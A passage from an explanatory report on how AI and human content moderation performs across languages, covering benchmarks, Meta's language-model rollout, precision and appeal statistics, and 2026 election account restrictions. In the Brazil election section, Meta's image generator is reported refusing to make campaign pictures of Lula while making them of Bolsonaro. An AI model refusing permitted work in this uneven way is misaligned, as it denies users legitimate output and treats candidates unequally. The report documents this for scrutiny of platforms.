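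These tests miss most of what makes moderation hard. If researchers translate the post in which a woman quotes an ethnic slur to condemn it, the translator may choose a dictionary word that nobody uses in speech, soften the slur, or leave it in English. Local slurs with no English equivalent never enter the test, and neither do nicknames for politicians or jokes about a neighbouring town. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about idiom and local knowledge. A test with one version per language also misses differences between dialects, such as those of Arabic.

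Translating English benchmarks is a common way to test systems in other languages because it takes little work. *AprielGuard* (2025) found few good multilingual benchmarks, so it tested its guard model on machine translations of its English ones. A system may fail such a test because of a translation error, and passing shows only that it can handle English speakers' concerns in another language.

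### The same posts under a translated policy

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, asked five models to judge the same Arabic YouTube comments, with instructions in either English or Arabic that defined sexism against women. Four of the models were built for Arabic, and the fifth was GPT-5.6 Terra.

Measured by F1 averaged over the two answers, models scored higher with English instructions than with Arabic ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, and the average advantage over all 40 was 0.04. The four Arabic models did better with English instructions in 30 of their 32 comparisons, which is odd for models built to work in Arabic. GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly better with Arabic instructions in four of its eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.006. For this leading model, then, the language of a one-sentence definition made no consistent difference to the average score. Decisions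 on individual comments may still have differed, and a one-sentence definition is a much easier text than a 3,000-word policy full of exceptions.

*BabelSafe* (2026) builds its test from regional AI regulations in their original languages, which avoids translating the rules. This suits a company that has to follow local law but is less relevant to a platform's own global policy, which is usually written in one language first.

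### Native posts and native judges

Bazaid and Zubiaga's experiment is an example of the third kind of test. They collected 6,731 comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic on videos about subjects such as marriage, work and dress. Three people born and still living in the relevant country labelled each comment, and the majority decided the label. The last three rows of the table give F1 averaged over the two answers. AraBERT is a small model that the researchers trained on about 1,500 labelled comments per dialect.

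| | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that the majority called sexist | 43% | 35% | 49% |
| Agreement among annotators (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| AraBERT | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Best of the four Arabic language models | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

GPT-5.6 Terra did worst on Egyptian comments, the ones people agreed on most, so human disagreement doesn't explain the gap. Some of the gap is probably due to the model flagging too many comments, which hurts its performance more where fewer comments are sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that the mix of comments didn't fully explain the gap.

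False alarms made up 71% to 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's mistakes. It flagged around a fifth of the comments that all three annotators had called not sexist. Among 89 false alarms that AraBERT and a similar trained model avoided, 35 were religious advice about modesty, such as a comment telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women and not a choice. All three annotators had called 23 of these 35 not sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra had the same definition as the annotators, who treated such advice as religion and reserved "sexist" for comments that policed women's modesty. The model's reading of "reinforces stereotypes" is arguably better, but a platform that adopts it should put it in the policy, where Egyptian users can read it and object.

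Neumann and colleagues note an expectation that drops in performance outside English will become negligible as models improve. That is plausible for drops caused by poor comprehension, but comprehension does not seem to have been the problem with the hijab comment.

Results by dialect differed in a second Arabic benchmark. For *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 24,051 safe and unsafe chatbot requests in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and in five dialects. The best system, a small model trained on part of this collection, scored 0.85 on Moroccan and between 0.95 and 0.97 on the other varieties. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Terra's results on sexism were best in Moroccan.

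Some of the high scores were too easy to get, though. In the Palestinian and Algerian portions, all the safe requests were about adult content and all the unsafe ones were about other topics, so a system could get full marks from the topic alone. The Moroccan, Syrian and Modern Standard Arabic portions mixed safe and unsafe requests on the same topics. The system scored 0.96 on the Syrian and Modern Standard portions, 11 points higher than on the Moroccan one, but it had at least twice as many examples to learn from. Zaghouani and colleagues attribute the gap to Moroccan Arabic's distinct vocabulary and its smaller share of the training data. Four small language models that worked from prompts scored only 0.70 to 0.74 overall, and telling them the dialect barely helped.

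Native tests use different posts and judges for each language, so a lower score in one language may reflect harder posts or stricter judges. Tonneau and colleagues' annotators, for example, agreed far less often in Spanish than in Turkish. This makes the Spanish labels less reliable, so no model can be expected to score equally well in both languages.

### Why the gaps arise

The best-known explanation is a shortage of training text. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a report for the American digital-rights organisation Center for Democracy and Technology, described how much more text is available in English than in any other language. Amharic and Haitian Creole had almost none. The text that exists for such languages is often mistranslated or comes from narrow sources, such as religious texts and Wikipedia, that do little to prepare a model for arguments in video comments.

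Multilingual models fill the gap with associations from better-documented languages, mainly English. In Nicholas and Bhatia's example, a model may link the word "dove" with peace in every language, although the Basque word, *uso*, can be an insult. They also warned that such failures are hard to find and fix. They were writing about models far weaker than today's, so their report is more useful for understanding the causes than for judging current performance.

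Another cause is that models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using a vocabulary drawn mostly from the languages that dominate their training data. A common English word is usually one token, while a Tamil word may take several. In Quechua, a single word can carry a string of suffixes that English would express as a phrase. More tokens cost more to process, which gives platforms a reason to keep a long policy in English. The model also has to assemble the meaning from fragments that were less common in its training data.

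Models trained mainly on English may also reason in English even when a post is in another language. This would be like translating the post inside the model, with the same risk of losing a double meaning. The Arabic models' better scores with English instructions fit this explanation but don't prove it, since those models may have seen more English instructions in training.

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE only on American English, and the Oversight Board warned in 2024 against testing enforcement systems only in English. A policy tested only in English may have examples and exceptions that resolve English cases but don't cover cases in other languages.

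Native reviewers can be hard to find. Bazaid and Zubiaga first recruited annotators by country of residence, but some gave labels very different from everyone else's, so they then required that nationality, birthplace and residence all match. Where people are scarce, models may supply the labels instead. For part of PolyGuard's training data, Kumar, Jain and colleagues relied on GPT-4o alone, because the other model they used for English performed poorly in other languages. If GPT-4o mislabels a Thai example, that label is then treated as correct. Crowdsourced systems can also lack people. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), on the user-written fact-checks that X calls Community Notes, points out that a small language may have too few raters for the system to work, even if those raters hold a fair range of views.

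### Too much enforcement and too little

People who speak a poorly served language may have harmless posts removed and still face abuse that stays up. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that the AfriHate researchers, who built a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages, noted documented cases of both in the Global South and attributed the wrongful removals to keyword spotting out of context.

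Removing harmless posts and missing abuse can have the same cause. A system that understands little of a language relies on the few words it recognises, so it removes posts that contain them, whatever the posts mean, and misses abuse phrased in other words. Changing the threshold for removal reduces one failure but increases the other. Both failures are especially likely to affect speakers who switch languages mid-sentence or write one language in another's script, because their posts resemble neither language's training data.

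*Think Outside the Data* (2025) draws on interviews with 22 AI experts who work on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. Its examples of content moderation predate the current generation of models. Companies repeatedly failed to deal with ethnic hate speech in Swahili and removed Tamil news articles as dangerous speech. In Arabic, they left harmful content up and quietly limited the reach of posts about Palestine.

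Sometimes the imbalance is a company's choice. At a panel in June 2025, Marwa Fatafta of the digital-rights group Access Now said that a hate-speech classifier had existed for Arabic but not for Hebrew, so Arabic speakers faced too much enforcement and Hebrew speakers too little. According to Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025), a report on the panel, she added that Meta had lowered the confidence required to act on Arabic content from 85% to 25% during crises. If those confidence scores were accurate, three in four posts just above the new threshold would have been harmless.

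F1 is a poor measure of fairness between languages because it can be the same for two languages with very different errors. A system with 90% precision and 50% recall in one language, and 50% precision and 90% recall in another, has an F1 of 0.64 in both. Speakers of the first language still see the half of the abuse that the system misses, while half of the removals in the second are wrongful.

### Meta's 98%

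In March 2026, Meta announced more advanced AI systems for enforcing its rules (*Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*). The company says the systems cover the languages of 98% of internet users, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to slang, regional code words and cultural nuance.

Meta gives its previous coverage as 80 languages but its new coverage as 98% of people, so we can't tell from the announcement how many languages it has added. Someone who speaks Quechua and Spanish would presumably count as covered once the systems handle Spanish. Meta's earlier coverage claims don't inspire much confidence either. Nicholas and Bhatia record that in 2021 Meta said one of its models could detect harmful content in all 100 languages it was trained on, 20 more than the company now gives as its previous coverage.

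A language model will return a verdict on a post in almost any language, including those its developer never tested, but that doesn't mean the verdict is accurate. Llama Guard officially supports eight languages, and Polish is not one of them, according to *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish safety benchmark.

Meta reports that in early results, its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, but the announcement doesn't break this down by language. Meta says it will deploy the systems once they consistently outperform its current methods. It matters whether they must do so in every language or only on average. If a language makes up 1% of posts, doubling its error rate from 10% to 20% raises the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) explains that the developers of a recent guard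 model publish scores by language to catch this problem.

To settle this, Meta would have to publish the new systems' precision and recall in each language, measured against labels from native-speaking reviewers, and how often those reviewers agree. Precision is fairly easy to measure because reviewers only recheck a sample of removals. Measuring recall requires a sample of all posts, including those that stayed up. Estimating recall to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 violations, so reviewers would have to read about 3,300 posts per language if 3% of posts break the rules, and ten times as many if 0.3% do. Meta is large enough to afford this in any language for which it can find reviewers.

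The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. Under the current rules, they must report accuracy, precision and recall, and explain their method (*Accounting for Trust and Safety*, 2026).

Compliance is uneven. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, which doesn't separate the languages of a multilingual country such as Belgium, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn, listing it as reporting on 22 languages in one place and by country in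 another.

Meta's earlier *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives a cruder measure for each language. It reports the share of automatically actioned content that Meta later restored, for the first half of 2025. Unlike the overturn rate defined above, this measure divides by all automated actions, not only those that users appealed.

| Language | Share later restored |
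|---|---|
| Slovenian | 5.9% |
| Romanian | 6.0% |
| English | 10.7% |
| German | 18.5% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Maltese | 24.7% |

English is in the middle, with 12 languages below it and 11 above. If restorations tracked mistakes, Facebook's automation would be nearly twice as reliable in Slovenian as in English, which is hard to believe. Slovenian speakers may appeal less often, perhaps because they can't easily do so in their own language, or reviewers may uphold more decisions. Meta calls the rate only a rough indicator, since some restored posts did break the rules and some mistakes are never corrected. The rate also omits violations that the systems missed. It does show that an average can mislead, because the rate for Facebook and Instagram together, across a wider range of content and accounts, was 4.1%, lower than for any single language in the Facebook table.

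All these figures predate the March 2026 announcement. Meta has since reported on the first half of 2026, but it plans to introduce the new systems over several years, so any figure for that period would largely describe the old systems. Because the law covers only the EU's official languages, it doesn't require Meta to publish anything about its accuracy in Arabic, Tamil, Swahili, Amharic or Quechua.

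## What platforms' own records show

Benchmarks and experiments test models on posts researchers chose, but only a platform can measure how its systems perform on everything its users post. In December 2025, while preparing to shift work from human reviewers to language models, Meta began publishing an estimate of how many of its removals are correct.

### Meta's switch to language models

In 2025 Meta was still testing language models. In one test, they outperformed both its existing automation and its human reviewers at finding accounts that impersonate celebrities, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The company planned to adopt such models over the next few years and to concentrate human reviewers on the most sensitive and difficult areas.

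In March 2026, Meta announced the rollout and said it would rely less on the outside companies that supply many of its reviewers. The announcement mentions only "more advanced AI systems", but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identifies them as tools built on large language models. Several of the early successes Meta listed have little to do with interpreting a rule. One system flagged a stolen account because someone had logged in from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. Another identified a fake sports shop by its real logo, low prices and odd web address. These results don't show whether a model can tell a slur used as an insult from one quoted to condemn it.

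By June 2026, language models had already replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). Meta aimed to raise that share to at least 90% for some categories of violation by the end of the year. Since reviewers' queues contain the posts that Meta's older tools missed or could not settle, the models have probably taken over many of the harder cases.

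Meta told the Financial Times that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. If "errors" means wrongful removals, the models would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly. The share of removals that were correct would rise modestly, from 90% to 92%. If "errors" also includes missed violations, wrongful removals could have changed by more or less than 13%.

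Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes the testing in general terms. Before deploying a model, Meta compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is sensible because the experienced reviewers set a standard that ordinary reviewers can also fall short of. Meta doesn't say how often the experienced reviewers agree with one another, so readers can't tell how close to that standard a model could get.

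Some Meta employees told the Financial Times that the rollout of AI moderation was too fast and had too little oversight. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), critics inside the company said that the models blocked or hid harmless content and that Meta lacked adequate measures of their performance. Meta rejects this criticism. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* attributes the complaint about harmless content to a single insider. That complaint could be true even if the models make 13% fewer errors than people, as Meta claims, because they would still make many. The complaint about measurement is more serious, because the 13% figure comes from Meta's own measurements.

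Meta has also told staff to switch moderation from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark, so results from tests of Gemini may no longer apply. Heise reports that Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' decisions on appeals. As models take over more reviews, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to train its models on unless it pays people to make them for training.

### Decisions that Meta reserves for people

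Meta says people will still make the final decision when a user appeals against having an account disabled, and will handle reports to law enforcement. People also write the policies and train and monitor the models. In the March announcement, Meta is vaguer and promises only that people will "play a key role" in these high-risk decisions.

Neither text promises that a person will decide whether to disable an account in the first place, or hear an appeal over a single post. Even the promise about disabled accounts is in doubt. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that people whom Meta had banned by mistake could often appeal only to more AI.

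### How Meta estimates precision

Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company estimates the precision of its enforcement. Meta samples content it has acted on, and people label each item as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. The samples cover several languages, and Meta uses a 95% confidence range to express sampling uncertainty. The measure covers most enforcement actions under the Community Standards.

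| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | More than 90% | More than 87% |
| End of the first half of 2026 | About 91% | About 92% |

The newer figures come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). On Instagram, the share of removals that were wrong may have fallen from nearly 13% to about 8%. On Facebook, the rounded figures are too close to show a change.

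Meta's figures for Instagram pool removals by older classifiers, human reviewers and language models, and Meta gives no separate score for each, so it is too early to credit language models with the improvement. Overall precision can also rise because the mix of removals changes. Suppose 80% of removals are for nudity, with a precision of 95%, and 20% are for bullying, with a precision of 70%. Overall precision is 90%. If nudity grows to 90% of removals, overall precision rises to 92.5%, even though no decision has become more accurate. The figures are still somewhat reassuring. If the models had done far worse than the reviewers they replaced, precision would probably have fallen, unless review requests lead to only a small share of all removals.

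A half-yearly average can also hide a short failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclose that a bug in the last quarter of 2025 more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period". If precision was normally 90% and the number of correct removals stayed constant, doubling the false positives would have reduced precision to 82% while the bug lasted.

### Why 90% still means millions of mistakes

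Meta compares its mistakes with everything that people posted. Of the "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, it removed less than 1%, and removed less than 0.1% wrongly. A simple formula converts such percentages into numbers of posts:

wrongful removals = content posted × share removed × (1 − precision)

The next table uses assumed values of 200 billion pieces of content, the low end of "hundreds of billions", and 90% precision. Meta didn't give the exact share it removed, so the table shows results for three possible shares.

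| Share of content removed | Removed in the quarter | Wrongly removed | Wrongly removed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20 million | 2 million | About 22,000 |
| 0.1% | 200 million | 20 million | About 220,000 |
| 0.9% | 1.8 billion | 180 million | About 2 million |

Even if Meta removed only one piece of content in 10,000, wrongful removals would number in the millions. Some of these mistakes barely affect the people who posted the content, while others add a strike to their account or silence them at an important moment, but each mistake lowers precision by the same amount.

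The 0.1% figure looks small mainly because most posts are harmless, which also distorts raw agreement. About one in ten of Meta's removals was a mistake.

### Why precision says nothing about recall or consistency

Meta measures its precision by sampling only content it acted on. If Meta removes 1,000 posts, 910 of them correctly, its precision is 91% whether users posted 1,000 violations or 10,000. Its recall, the share of all violations it removes, would be 91% in the first case and 9% in the second. A platform can therefore raise its precision by acting only on obvious violations. Meta attributes the drop in its mistakes in 2025 partly to more targeted use of automation, which may also have let more violations through.

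Meta also publishes prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people view breaks its rules. Prevalence gives some information about missed violations, but it doesn't measure recall, the share of violations that are caught, because it also rises when people post more violations. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from about 0.15% to 0.20% in the first half of 2026, which Meta attributed to world events.

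Over the same period, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models that it deployed to close gaps in enforcement. This is some of the best evidence from live traffic that the models help, but Meta may have changed how it measures prevalence at the same time. It said in March that it was starting to use AI for this measurement and that its next reports would reflect the change. Changes in labelling can greatly affect measured prevalence. When Meta improved its reviewer training in late 2025, the apparent prevalence of adult content on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to the labelling.

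Precision is no better as a measure of consistency. Suppose two people quote the same slur to condemn it, and Meta removes only one of the posts. If the removal enters the sample, it counts as one mistake in the precision figure, but nobody compares it with the post that stayed up. Meta would also have to publish flip rates to show how consistent its systems are.

### Election accounts in autumn 2026

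In September and October 2026, Meta restricted several accounts active in the elections in Brazil and the United States, then reversed each restriction.

| Date | What Meta restricted | Reason it gave | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | Ads from the campaign page of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva | Unspecified activities that broke its rules | Brief; Lula's party appealed |
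| September 23 | The Instagram profile of Revelando Brasil, a journalism project | A video that broke its guidelines | Several hours |
| October 17 | The Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition | Traffic that resembled a bot | About 90 minutes |
| October 27 | "Latinos Con Angie", an Instagram account of a Senate candidate in Florida | Rules on account integrity | Restored by early the next morning |

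Meta gave its most detailed explanation for the suspension of No Kings' Instagram account, which went down during a national day of protest and early voting. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that a tool from Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts, at about four times the normal rate, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026). If Stone is right, a security system reacted to the speed of the requests and didn't judge any post against a content rule. The only language model in his explanation generated the traffic, so the suspension would not be evidence about how a language model reads a policy.

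The coalition's case is evidence of how fast Meta corrects a mistake. An automated review found the error after about an hour, but the coalition didn't regain full access until 5:33 p.m., about four hours after the account went down. The coalition said Meta's explanation did not "add up".

The Florida account belonged to Angie Nixon, a Democrat, whose campaign was posting from a rally for Puerto Rican voters a week before the election. Carbonaro (2026), in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*, reports that Instagram's notice faulted the account "or activity on it" without identifying a post. The notice gave Nixon until April 25, 2027 to appeal, nearly six months after the vote. Wallace reports that Meta blamed its automation in this case too. Meta's explanation doesn't identify the kind of system, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a language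 model was involved.

The restriction on Lula's ads may have involved a content policy, since the Oversight Board says that Meta enforced its fraud policies too heavily against his ad accounts. A language model or an older classifier could have misapplied those policies, but Meta spoke only of technical errors. The takedown of Revelando Brasil comes closest to a decision about what someone said. *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions* (Martins, 2026) reports that the profile had just published a popular video about alleged links between Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, and political scandals. According to the project, Meta said that the video violated its guidelines but gave no further explanation. Meta later restored the profile "after internal review" and apologised, but it did not name the rule or the system that had applied it.

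Lula's campaign also complained about Meta tools that aren't used to moderate posts. Dias (2026) recounts in *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil's Runoff Presidential Election* that Meta's translation tool turned "Flávio, future prisoner" into "Flávio future president", and that its image generator refused to make campaign pictures of Lula but made them of Bolsonaro. Errors like these could influence an election, but they provide little evidence about moderation.

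### What Brazil's electoral court and the Oversight Board asked for

The campaign complained to Brazil's Superior Electoral Court on October 10. Five days later, Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze ordered Meta not to remove posts, restrict searches or reduce the reach of political content in ways that created an imbalance between the candidates. According to Bot Mutiny's *Brazil Electoral Court Judge Orders Meta to Treat Lula and Bolsonaro Equally* (2026), he also required Meta's AI tool to apply identical criteria to both candidates. The fine for disobeying was 500,000 reais a day, about $98,000. Kusumoto (2026) reported in *TSE forma maioria para determinar que Meta não interfira em conteúdo* that a majority of the court backed the order on October 16.

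On October 19, the court found Meta's response insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove it was treating the candidates equally. Reports differ on the penalty. Dominican Republic Post's *Brazilian court orders Meta to prove Lula and Bolsonaro get equal treatment* (2026), reprinted from Al Jazeera, says the court doubled the fine, while MercoPress' *Meta races the clock to prove to Brazil’s electoral court* (2026) says the fine would double only if Meta failed to show compliance. By November 3, after Lula had won the runoff, the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

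Meta denied any bias and again blamed technical problems. It promised that a person would review any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's ad account within two hours (Savarese, 2026, *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally*). Federal prosecutors called the company's earlier answers generic and insufficient (Martins, 2026, *On Eve of Vote, Brazil's Federal Prosecution Office Demands Answers from Meta*). They sued Meta on October 21.

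The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate, and that this undermined Meta's explanation. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo had also reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts faced more restrictions than Bolsonaro's. The messages, if accurate, show unequal treatment in effect but don't establish intent, because a technical fault can easily affect one campaign more than another. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too.

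Reports from users can't settle the question either. CTRL+Z, a nonprofit that Dias co-founded and directs, collected more than 1,100 complaints about restricted accounts and reduced reach, over 90% of them from Lula's supporters. People chose whether to report, so this share depends heavily on who heard about the survey and who already distrusted Meta. A fair test would compare how often Meta removes rule-following posts from each side, but only Meta has the data for that.

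On October 20, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement about "recurring enforcement failures" in Meta's election work. They said that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the No Kings error, and that Meta's own experts should have reviewed the restrictions on Lula's ad accounts. They also asked why No Kings was not in cross-check, a programme that guarantees important civic organisations a human review before Meta takes a damaging decision. Cross-check would have helped only if it also applies to security systems that act within minutes, and the co-chairs didn't address whether it does. A week after the statement, Nixon's campaign lost its account during a rally.

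After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta for a measurable way to evaluate its work on elections. The co-chairs say that Meta still cites measures of activity, such as the number of ads stored or accounts removed, and has no public metrics for how well its enforcement works. Meta's published precision figure doesn't fill this gap, because Meta calculates it for pieces of content. It apparently doesn't count account suspensions or blocks on an account's ads, so all four restrictions in the table could have happened without changing it.

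### Who labels the sample, and whose posts it covers

Meta's own labellers decide whether a removal was correct, so precision measures how well enforcement matches Meta's current reading of its rules, which an outside reviewer may reject. If Meta's internal guidelines leave out an exception, as happened when the company misplaced a piece of guidance from 2017, a labeller who follows them will repeat the mistake and mark the wrongful removal as correct.

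Meta doesn't disclose how often its labellers disagree or whether they know that an item has already been removed, and both affect measured precision. If true precision is 91% and labellers misjudge 5% of items in each direction, measured precision will be about 87%. If labellers tend to defer to the original decision, measured precision will be too high.

A global average can hide differences between political groups as well as between languages. Suppose Meta removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by supporters of one party. If 27 of those 100 removals are wrong, compared with 63 of the other 900, overall precision is still 91%, but removals of that party's supporters' posts are nearly four times as likely to be wrong. Meta's EU reports break down some results by language, but its global precision figures don't.

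If precision is around 91%, a random sample of about 350 removals in each language is enough to estimate it to within three percentage points, so Meta could cover 50 languages by labelling 17,500 posts. Comparing political groups is harder because Meta would first have to infer its users' politics. But it already knows which accounts belong to which candidates and campaigns, so it could publish how often it restricted each side's accounts and how many of those restrictions it reversed.

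## What appeal records show

An appeal starts with someone outside the company who thinks a decision was wrong, whereas Meta's precision figures depend on its own labellers. Platforms record these appeals and their outcomes, and EU law requires them to publish some of the totals, which are large and easy to misread.

### Complaints to the platforms

In about two years under the Digital Services Act, people in the EU used platforms' internal complaint systems to contest 165 million moderation decisions. The platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Nearly all moderation in the EU enforces platforms' own rules. In the first half of 2025, only 1% of decisions concerned content that someone had reported as illegal.

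Platforms make somewhere between 17 million and 40 million moderation decisions a day in the EU, and people contested only about 1% of them. Platforms reversed 30% of the contested decisions, which is well under 1% of all decisions, but neither figure is the share of decisions that were wrong.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts. Users appeal 1,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 300 of them, an overturn rate of 30%. If those reversals are right, at least 300 of the 10,000 removals, or 3%, were wrong. Nobody has rechecked the other 9,000, and the true error rate depends mostly on them.

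| Share of the 9,000 unappealed removals that were wrong | All wrongful removals | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 3% |
| 10% | 1,200 | 12% |
| 30%, the same as among appeals | 3,000 | 30% |
| All | 9,300 | 93% |

If the platform was wrong to reject any of the other 700 appeals, the error rate is higher than the table shows. Both extremes are implausible, but appeal records don't show where the true rate lies between them. People whose posts plainly broke a rule have less reason to appeal, which suggests that fewer than 30% of the unappealed removals were wrong. But many people who lose a post unfairly don't bother to appeal or don't know that they can.

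The overturn rate also depends on how easy it is to appeal. If a small fee led half of the 700 people with bad cases to give up, the overturn rate would rise from 30% to 46%, even though the platform had removed the same posts. Making appeals easier could have the opposite effect. On November 30, 2026, the European Commission gave Meta four months to simplify how EU users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). If Meta's overturn rate changes in 2027, that may be because different people are appealing.

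### Disputes outside the platform

People in the EU can also take a dispute with a platform to an independent out-of-court body certified under EU law. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The European Commission describes this as restoring content and accounts, but the bodies' decisions don't bind the platforms.

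Caseloads have grown quickly since then. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

In most of the cases it decides, however, the Centre never sees the content. It asks the platform for the post, and if nothing arrives within 30 days it may rule for the user by default, without judging whether the post broke a rule. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) gives the following breakdown:

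| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |
| Platform overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |

The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the 2,907 cases it reviewed. Including default decisions, which it issues when a platform doesn't send the post, would raise the figure to 88%, but failing to send a post isn't evidence that the platform's decision was wrong. About half of all decisions in the Centre's first months, up to August 2025, were defaults, judging by figures from RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster.

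Disputes over suspended accounts, which the Centre began to accept in June 2025, explain much of the increase.

| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decisions after review | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| A removed post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A post left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

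When an account has been suspended, the Centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke a rule. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it, or send only the text of the user's profile. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the Centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two. The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers conducted for the European Commission, lists the exchange of case information as one of five main problem areas.

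The table also shows that the 59% mostly reflects missed violations, since nearly three quarters of the reviewed cases concerned posts that someone wanted the platform to take down. The Centre can open a link to a post that is still online, but only the platform can supply one that it has removed. For wrongful removals, the relevant figure is the 52%. In one of those cases, Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre overturned the removal, and Meta restored the photo in March 2026, about three months after the photographer submitted the dispute.

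Campaign groups also affect the figures. Three organisations that monitor hate speech brought about a third of the reviewed cases, more than 1,000, and the Centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them. These groups look for posts they believe break the rules, so their cases can't show how often platforms miss hate speech in general.

In the year to September 2026, the Centre's overturn rate in reviewed cases rose to 74%. Scam cases explain little of this rise. According to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026), the Centre reviewed content in nearly 5,000 cases, and more than 1,000 were about reported scams that platforms had left up. Without those cases, the overturn rate would still have been about 71%. Large batches from campaign groups may explain more. In March 2026, the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes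 about racist Instagram comments around a single football match, many comparing Black players to monkeys. By its spring report, the Centre had reviewed 20 of these disputes and overturned Meta's decision in all of them. A few hundred cases this clear would raise the Centre's overturn rate even if Meta's moderation stayed the same.

Figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, follow a similar pattern. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025, but in only 72.1% of those where it reviewed the substance of the case. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software.

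Winning a case often changes nothing for the user. At User Rights, people got the result they wanted in 69% of disputes with TikTok but in fewer than 7% of disputes with Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe ruled on more than 1,000 cases from the three hate-speech groups but knew of only a handful in which a platform had carried out its decision.

None of the eleven certified bodies charges users, and the platform pays even when it wins. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) argues that this encourages quantity over quality. It cites a laboratory experiment in which access to an outside dispute process made a provider's decisions more accurate. There, however, the outcome was binding, and complainants paid a fee that was refunded only if they won. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei's organisation convenes a working group of platforms,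 which have an interest in fewer cases. A fee would also deter people with good cases and little money. But because users choose the body, one with a reputation for siding with users could attract more paid work. These figures do not show that any body favours users for this reason, but the incentive is a reason not to treat the bodies' decisions as a neutral standard.

### What reversals can prove

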